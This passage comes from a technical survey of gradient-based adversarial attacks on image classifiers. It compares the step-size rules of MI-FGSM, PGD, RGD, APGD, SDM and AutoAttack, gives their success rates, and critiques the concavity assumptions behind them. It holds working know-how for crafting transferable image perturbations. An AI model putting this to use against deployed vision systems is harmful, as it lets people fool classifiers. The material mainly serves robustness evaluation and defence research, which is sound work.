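With β = 0, the denominator is |gᵢ| and the attack is MI-FGSM. AdaMI fooled Inception v3 38.4% of the time, compared with 36.8% for MI-FGSM, and DenseNet-121 51.5% of the time, compared with 47.2%. Its images were also less similar to the originals on a standard measure (34.6 compared with 30.3, where lower is more similar), so some of the gain may again come from larger perturbations. Adding the same change to VMI-FGSM barely affected its success rate on Inception v3 (49.0% compared with 48.4%).

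Research on training gives another reason to expect modest gains. Adam can be written as a sign step with momentum, multiplied by a separate damping factor for each weight. Balles and colleagues randomly shuffled these factors among the weights in one test and replaced them with their average in another. Both versions trained small image classifiers about as well as the original. This suggests that Adam works mainly as a sign method and that the separate factors matter less.

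### Steps that can only shrink

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% at two steps to 15.5% at twenty. They attribute the drop to the step size α/|gᵢ|, which fluctuates during the attack when it should shrink.

Overfitting to the surrogate explains the fall at least as well. With ten steps, I-FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.7% of images, so the attack succeeded against the model it was optimised on. Perturbation length could also contribute, because with the usual step size of ε/T, a two-step attack either moves each pixel by ε or returns it to its original value, while a twenty-step attack often moves it by an amount in between.

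Their remedy prevents each pixel's step size from rising. With m for the accumulated sum of normalised gradients, it repeats

dᵢ ← the smaller of 1/|mᵢ| and the previous dᵢ

δᵢ ← δᵢ + α·dᵢ·mᵢ, with clipping

In effect, this divides each entry of m by the largest size it has had so far. A pixel moves by the full α when its entry is at its largest so far, and by less otherwise. In the earlier worked example, the second pixel's accumulated entries were 0.8, 0.55 and 0.05. MI-FGSM moves this pixel by α each time. The new rule moves it by α, 0.69α and 0.06α, so the pixel slows down as the evidence for its direction weakens.

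The printed algorithm starts every dᵢ at 1, which would undo this. After division by the l1 norm, the entries of m are tiny, so 1/|mᵢ| is almost always far above 1 and dᵢ stays at 1. The attack would then add α·m, which is too small to change the image noticeably. The reported results suggest the experiments used a different scale or a much larger starting value.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | PiT-B |
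|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 59.4% | 36.3% | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| MI-FGSM, decaying steps | 67.2% | 41.3% | 13.4% | 23.3% |
| MEF | 94.9% | 91.2% | 65.3% | 81.1% |
| MEF, decaying steps | 96.4% | 93.4% | 58.7% | 78.8% |
| OPS | 98.0% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| OPS, decaying steps | 98.9% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |

Decaying steps improved all three attacks on the two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and Inception v3. On the two vision transformers, decaying steps hardly helped MI-FGSM and made MEF worse. The decaying versions began with steps two to four times as large as MI-FGSM's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decay.

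Attacks on models that match images with captions give better evidence. The original attacks took ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, so they could already move more than far enough to reach the edge of the budget. Decaying the step size raised the best attack's success rate from 25.2% to 33.4% in one difficult transfer, from a convolutional model to TCL, a transformer-based model.

Tao and colleagues also prove that, for a concave loss, the gap between the highest loss and the loss at the average of the attack's iterates is O(1/√T) after T steps. The theorem requires the step size α to shrink in proportion to 1/√t at step t. In their experiments, they kept α constant, took ten steps and used the final point instead of the average, so the theorem doesn't cover the attack they tested.

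### Why the loss is not usually concave

The AdaMI theorem also assumes a concave loss. Both papers justify the assumption by pointing out that an adversarial example lies close to the clean image and has a higher loss. That doesn't establish concavity, because a linear or convex loss can also rise between two nearby points.

For a ReLU network, the curvature is easy to work out within any region where no unit switches on or off. The network's scores Z are linear functions of the input there, and the cross-entropy is

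J = −Z_y + ln(e^(Z₁) + e^(Z₂) + …)

The first term is linear, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. The loss is therefore convex within each such region, whereas the theorems assume it is concave.

Convexity changes what good optimisation looks like. If the whole box lies inside one region, the highest loss is at a corner. A convex function also never falls below its linear approximation, so any step s within the region satisfies

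J(x + δ + s, y) ≥ J(x + δ, y) + g·s

A sign step makes g·s positive unless g is zero, and clipping can't make it negative. The loss therefore can't fall within the region, however large the step. Shrinking the steps is unnecessary there and may only delay the attack in reaching a corner.

Averaging the points along the path, as in the theorems, can also weaken the attack. The loss at the average point is at least the average of the losses if the loss is concave, but at most that average if it is convex. For example, two opposite corners can both have high loss while their average is the clean image, where the loss is low.

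Real budgets usually contain many linear regions, and the loss can bend downwards where they meet. A ReLU network's loss is convex within each region, so unless it is flat there, its local maxima inside the box can occur only at these joins. In the two-pixel trap, for example, the peak lies where two joins cross. The gradient jumps at the joins, so the guarantees for smooth losses fail too. Neither set of theorems therefore establishes how a sign attack behaves on a ReLU network.

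### Raw gradients with a hidden variable

Yang and colleagues, in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, asked whether an attack could drop the sign altogether. Replacing it with the raw gradient made PGD weaker in most of their tests. They argue that part of the problem is clipping, which erases how far beyond the edge a large gradient would have taken a pixel. Their alternative, RGD, stores an unclipped perturbation h and clips only the copy that it applies to the image:

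h ← h + α·∇J(x + clip(h), y)

Suppose large gradients have pushed a pixel's hidden value to 3ε, while the pixel in the image has changed by only ε. A small gradient in the opposite direction would immediately reduce an ordinary clipped perturbation, but here the hidden value must fall by more than 2ε before the image changes.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each method. The first number in each cell is robust accuracy, and the second is the share of pixel values at the edge of the budget.

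| Steps | PGD with signs | Raw gradient, clipped | Raw gradient, hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51%, 31.7% | 58.74%, 24.2% | 55.65%, 34.5% |
| 2 | 52.80%, 52.5% | 50.36%, 39.6% | 47.58%, 52.5% |
| 4 | 44.89%, 78.1% | 45.58%, 52.2% | 43.97%, 64.3% |
| 7 | 43.19%, 86.9% | 44.54%, 59.1% | 42.88%, 70.6% |

After seven steps, RGD was the strongest attack even though it left more values inside the budget than PGD, so reaching the edge of the budget is not enough to explain success. The early lead over PGD is less informative, because PGD started from a random point and the two raw-gradient methods started from the clean image. Those two methods use the same formula for the first step, so the difference between 58.74% and 55.65% must come from their tuned step sizes.

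After seven steps, RGD led PGD by about 31 of the 10,000 test images. The lead was larger at ε = 16/255, where the same kind of network kept 13.37% accuracy under RGD, 14.19% under PGD and 19.11% under clipped raw gradients. The gap between RGD and PGD narrowed as the steps increased to 20. RGD also transferred better. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 8/255, it fooled DenseNet-121 59.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for PGD and 24.3% for clipped raw gradients.

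RGD has the same form as dual averaging, an established method for constrained optimisation. If h starts at zero, the perturbation is always

δ = clip(α × the sum of all gradients so far)

This is also the allowed perturbation that maximises (the sum of gradients)·δ − ‖δ‖₂²/(2α), which is how dual averaging chooses its next point. The connection explains why the hidden variable helps without needing what Yang and colleagues call an "adversarial distribution". RGD adds up every gradient at full size, much as MI-FGSM with μ = 1 adds up every normalised gradient. With a very large α, clipping moves every pixel with a nonzero sum to the edge of its allowed range, so RGD uses only the signs of the sum.

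The theorem in the paper gives less support. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, it sets an upper bound on the gain from one step, which grows with the size of the move and with the loss before and after it. Yang and colleagues infer that larger moves produce larger gains, but an upper bound doesn't guarantee any gain, and a large move in the wrong direction also satisfies the theorem.

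Dropping the sign means more tuning. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from 1 to more than 30,000 for the raw-gradient methods, because input gradients vary so much in size. For PGD, they needed to search only from 0.2ε to 2ε.

### Random steps and APGD

*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) keeps the sign but randomises the step size. At every step, it multiplies each pixel's sign by a separate random number between 0 and 2a, so the average step size is a. This breaks up cycles in which an attack jumps back and forth between two points. It would also move the attack off the line in the two-pixel trap, although in a random direction.

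On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, random step sizes lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100 steps. Ordinary PGD with 20 steps and ten restarts reached 45.21%, so randomness mainly saved computation. On MNIST, random step sizes still helped with 500 steps, lowering accuracy from 91.91% to 91.00%.

APGD adjusts the step size according to the attack's progress. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it so that the user chooses only the number of steps. For an l-infinity budget, each step computes

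q ← clip(δ + η·sign(g))

δ ← clip(δ + 0.75·(q − δ) + 0.25·(the last change in δ))

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the box, so at first q is always the corner that FGSM would produce from the current gradient. APGD moves three quarters of the way towards q. Apart from the momentum term, this is a Frank-Wolfe step with γ = 0.75.

APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints, which get closer together. In a run of 100 steps, they come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if either of these conditions holds:

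- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't halve η at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving η, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far. The rule needs no estimate of how quickly the gradient changes, because it only compares losses. The rule would soon detect the one-pixel attack that jumps between opposite edges, since at most half of those steps raise the loss. But it doesn't fix every fault of the sign, because halving η changes only how far APGD moves. If APGD started from the clean image in the two-pixel trap, it would stay on the same line.

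Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss doesn't depend on the scale of a model's scores, so inflated scores like those of a distilled network can't make its gradient vanish:

DLR = −(Z_y − the highest wrong score)/(the highest score − the third-highest score)

If the correct label scores 5 and the next two labels score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.5.

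They compared the losses and step-size rules on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy. The fixed-step results come from the strongest of six versions of PGD.

| Loss | PGD, fixed steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Adjusting the step size lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the step-size rule, as Carlini and Wagner had found when they compared losses and optimisers.

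APGD supplies two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for new defences. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a targeted DLR loss for nine wrong labels. The remaining attacks are FAB, also run for nine wrong labels, and Square Attack, run with 5,000 queries. APGD and FAB take 100 steps per run. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack needs no gradients, so a defence that disrupts one attack may still fail against another.

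Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. Many of the original evaluations had used PGD, so sign steps with poor settings had made models look more robust than they were. AutoAttack corrected these estimates, although half of its attacks also use sign steps.

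Yang and colleagues later replaced the first two of APGD's 100 steps with RGD steps. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points on ten of eleven models and left it unchanged on the other. Once an attack has enough steps and a good rule for shortening them, the choice between signs and raw gradients seems to matter little.

### SDM: the same sign step with a different loss

In May 2026, Liu, Hu and colleagues proposed *SDM*, a competitor to APGD that uses ordinary sign steps of fixed size but changes the loss during the attack. They change the loss because a higher cross-entropy does not always mean that the model misclassifies the image. In one example, a failed attack reached a loss of 1.196, while a successful attack on the same image reached only 1.057.

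SDM works in stages. The first lowers the probability P_y of the correct label. Later stages raise P_w, the highest probability of any wrong label, relative to P_y. While the model is still right, stage n maximises

(P_w − P_y)/(P_w − P_n)

where P_n is the nth-highest probability and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The attack can raise this ratio by closing the gap between P_w and P_y or by lowering P_n, which leaves more probability for the leading wrong label. After the last stage, the attack begins a new cycle from the point it has reached.

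The sign step suits this loss particularly well because it ignores the size of the gradient. In stage 2, P_n equals P_w while the attack is failing, so the denominator is only the constant 10⁻¹⁰ and the gradient is very large. A raw-gradient step would be useless without rescaling.

The next table gives success rates on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. Each attack had 500 steps, which APGD split into ten runs of 50.

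| Attack | Standard | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fixed budget | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
| APGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |

SDM did best on all four models. On average it beat APGD by 4.2 points but the Carlini and Wagner attack by only 1.8, so much of its lead over APGD probably comes from not using cross-entropy. The fairest comparison would be with APGD using the DLR loss. Liu and colleagues report that SDM alone performs about as well as the full AutoAttack, and that combining the two works better than either alone.

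On the model with standard adversarial training, their results show APGD ahead of SDM at 16/255, by 92.93% to 92.63%, and at both larger budgets, which contradicts their claim that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget they tested. Their comparison of attacks with few steps also puts APGD at a disadvantage. For a total of ten steps, they split APGD into five runs of two steps each, which are too short for its step-halving rule to take effect.

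### The update rules side by side

The step-size reading lets us compare attacks that look quite different. Each attack chooses a direction, divides it by something, and keeps the result within its limits. The third column of the table shows what each attack divides by. "Own size" means that the attack divides each component of the direction by its absolute value, which gives a sign step. The entries for FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and most later attacks are for an l-infinity budget, and those for DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack are for the l2 norm.

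| Attack | Direction | Divided by | How it limits the perturbation | Source of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Gradient of the penalised objective | Estimated curvature | Size penalty | Target |
| FGSM | Gradient at the clean image | Own size | Single step of size ε | Target or surrogate |
| I-FGSM, PGD | Current gradient | Own size | Clipping | Target or surrogate |
| Projected gradient method | Current gradient | Nothing | Projection | Target |
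| RGD | Sum of all gradients | Nothing | Clipping a copy | Target or surrogate |
| Frank-Wolfe | Running average of gradients | Own size | Averaging allowed points | Target |
| DeepFool | Gradient of a score difference | Squared length of the gradient | Stopping at the boundary | Target |
| Carlini and Wagner | Running average of gradients | Root of the average square | Size penalty | Target |
| DDN | Current gradient | Length of the gradient | Rescaling to an adjustable ε | Target |
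| FMN | Current gradient | Length of the gradient | Projection onto an adjustable budget | Target |
| MI-FGSM | Sum of normalised gradients | Own size | Steps that add up to ε | Surrogate |
| NI-FGSM | The same sum, with gradients from a point ahead | Own size | Clipping | Surrogate |
| VMI-FGSM | The same sum, corrected with nearby gradients | Own size | Clipping | Surrogate |
| AdaI-FGM | Current gradient | Root of the sum of past squares | Clipping | Surrogate |
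| AdaMI-FGM | Current gradient, plus part of the last move | Root of the sum of past squares | Clipping | Surrogate |
| AdaMI | Sum of normalised gradients | Root of the sum's average square | Clipping | Surrogate |
| MI-FGSM, decaying steps | Sum of normalised gradients | Largest size so far | Clipping | Surrogate |
| WITCHcraft | Current gradient | Own size, then multiplied by a random number | Clipping | Target |
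| APGD | Current gradient, plus part of the last move | Own size, with a step size that halves | Clipping | Target |
| SDM | Gradient of a loss that changes by stage | Own size | Clipping | Target |
| ZOO | Running average of estimated gradients | Root of the average square | Size penalty | Target's scores |
| NES attack | Estimated gradient | Own size | Clipping | Target's scores |
| SignHunter | Signs found by trial | Own size | Every pixel moves by ε | Target's scores |
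| HopSkipJump | Estimated direction across the boundary | Own size | Searching back towards the clean image | Target's labels |
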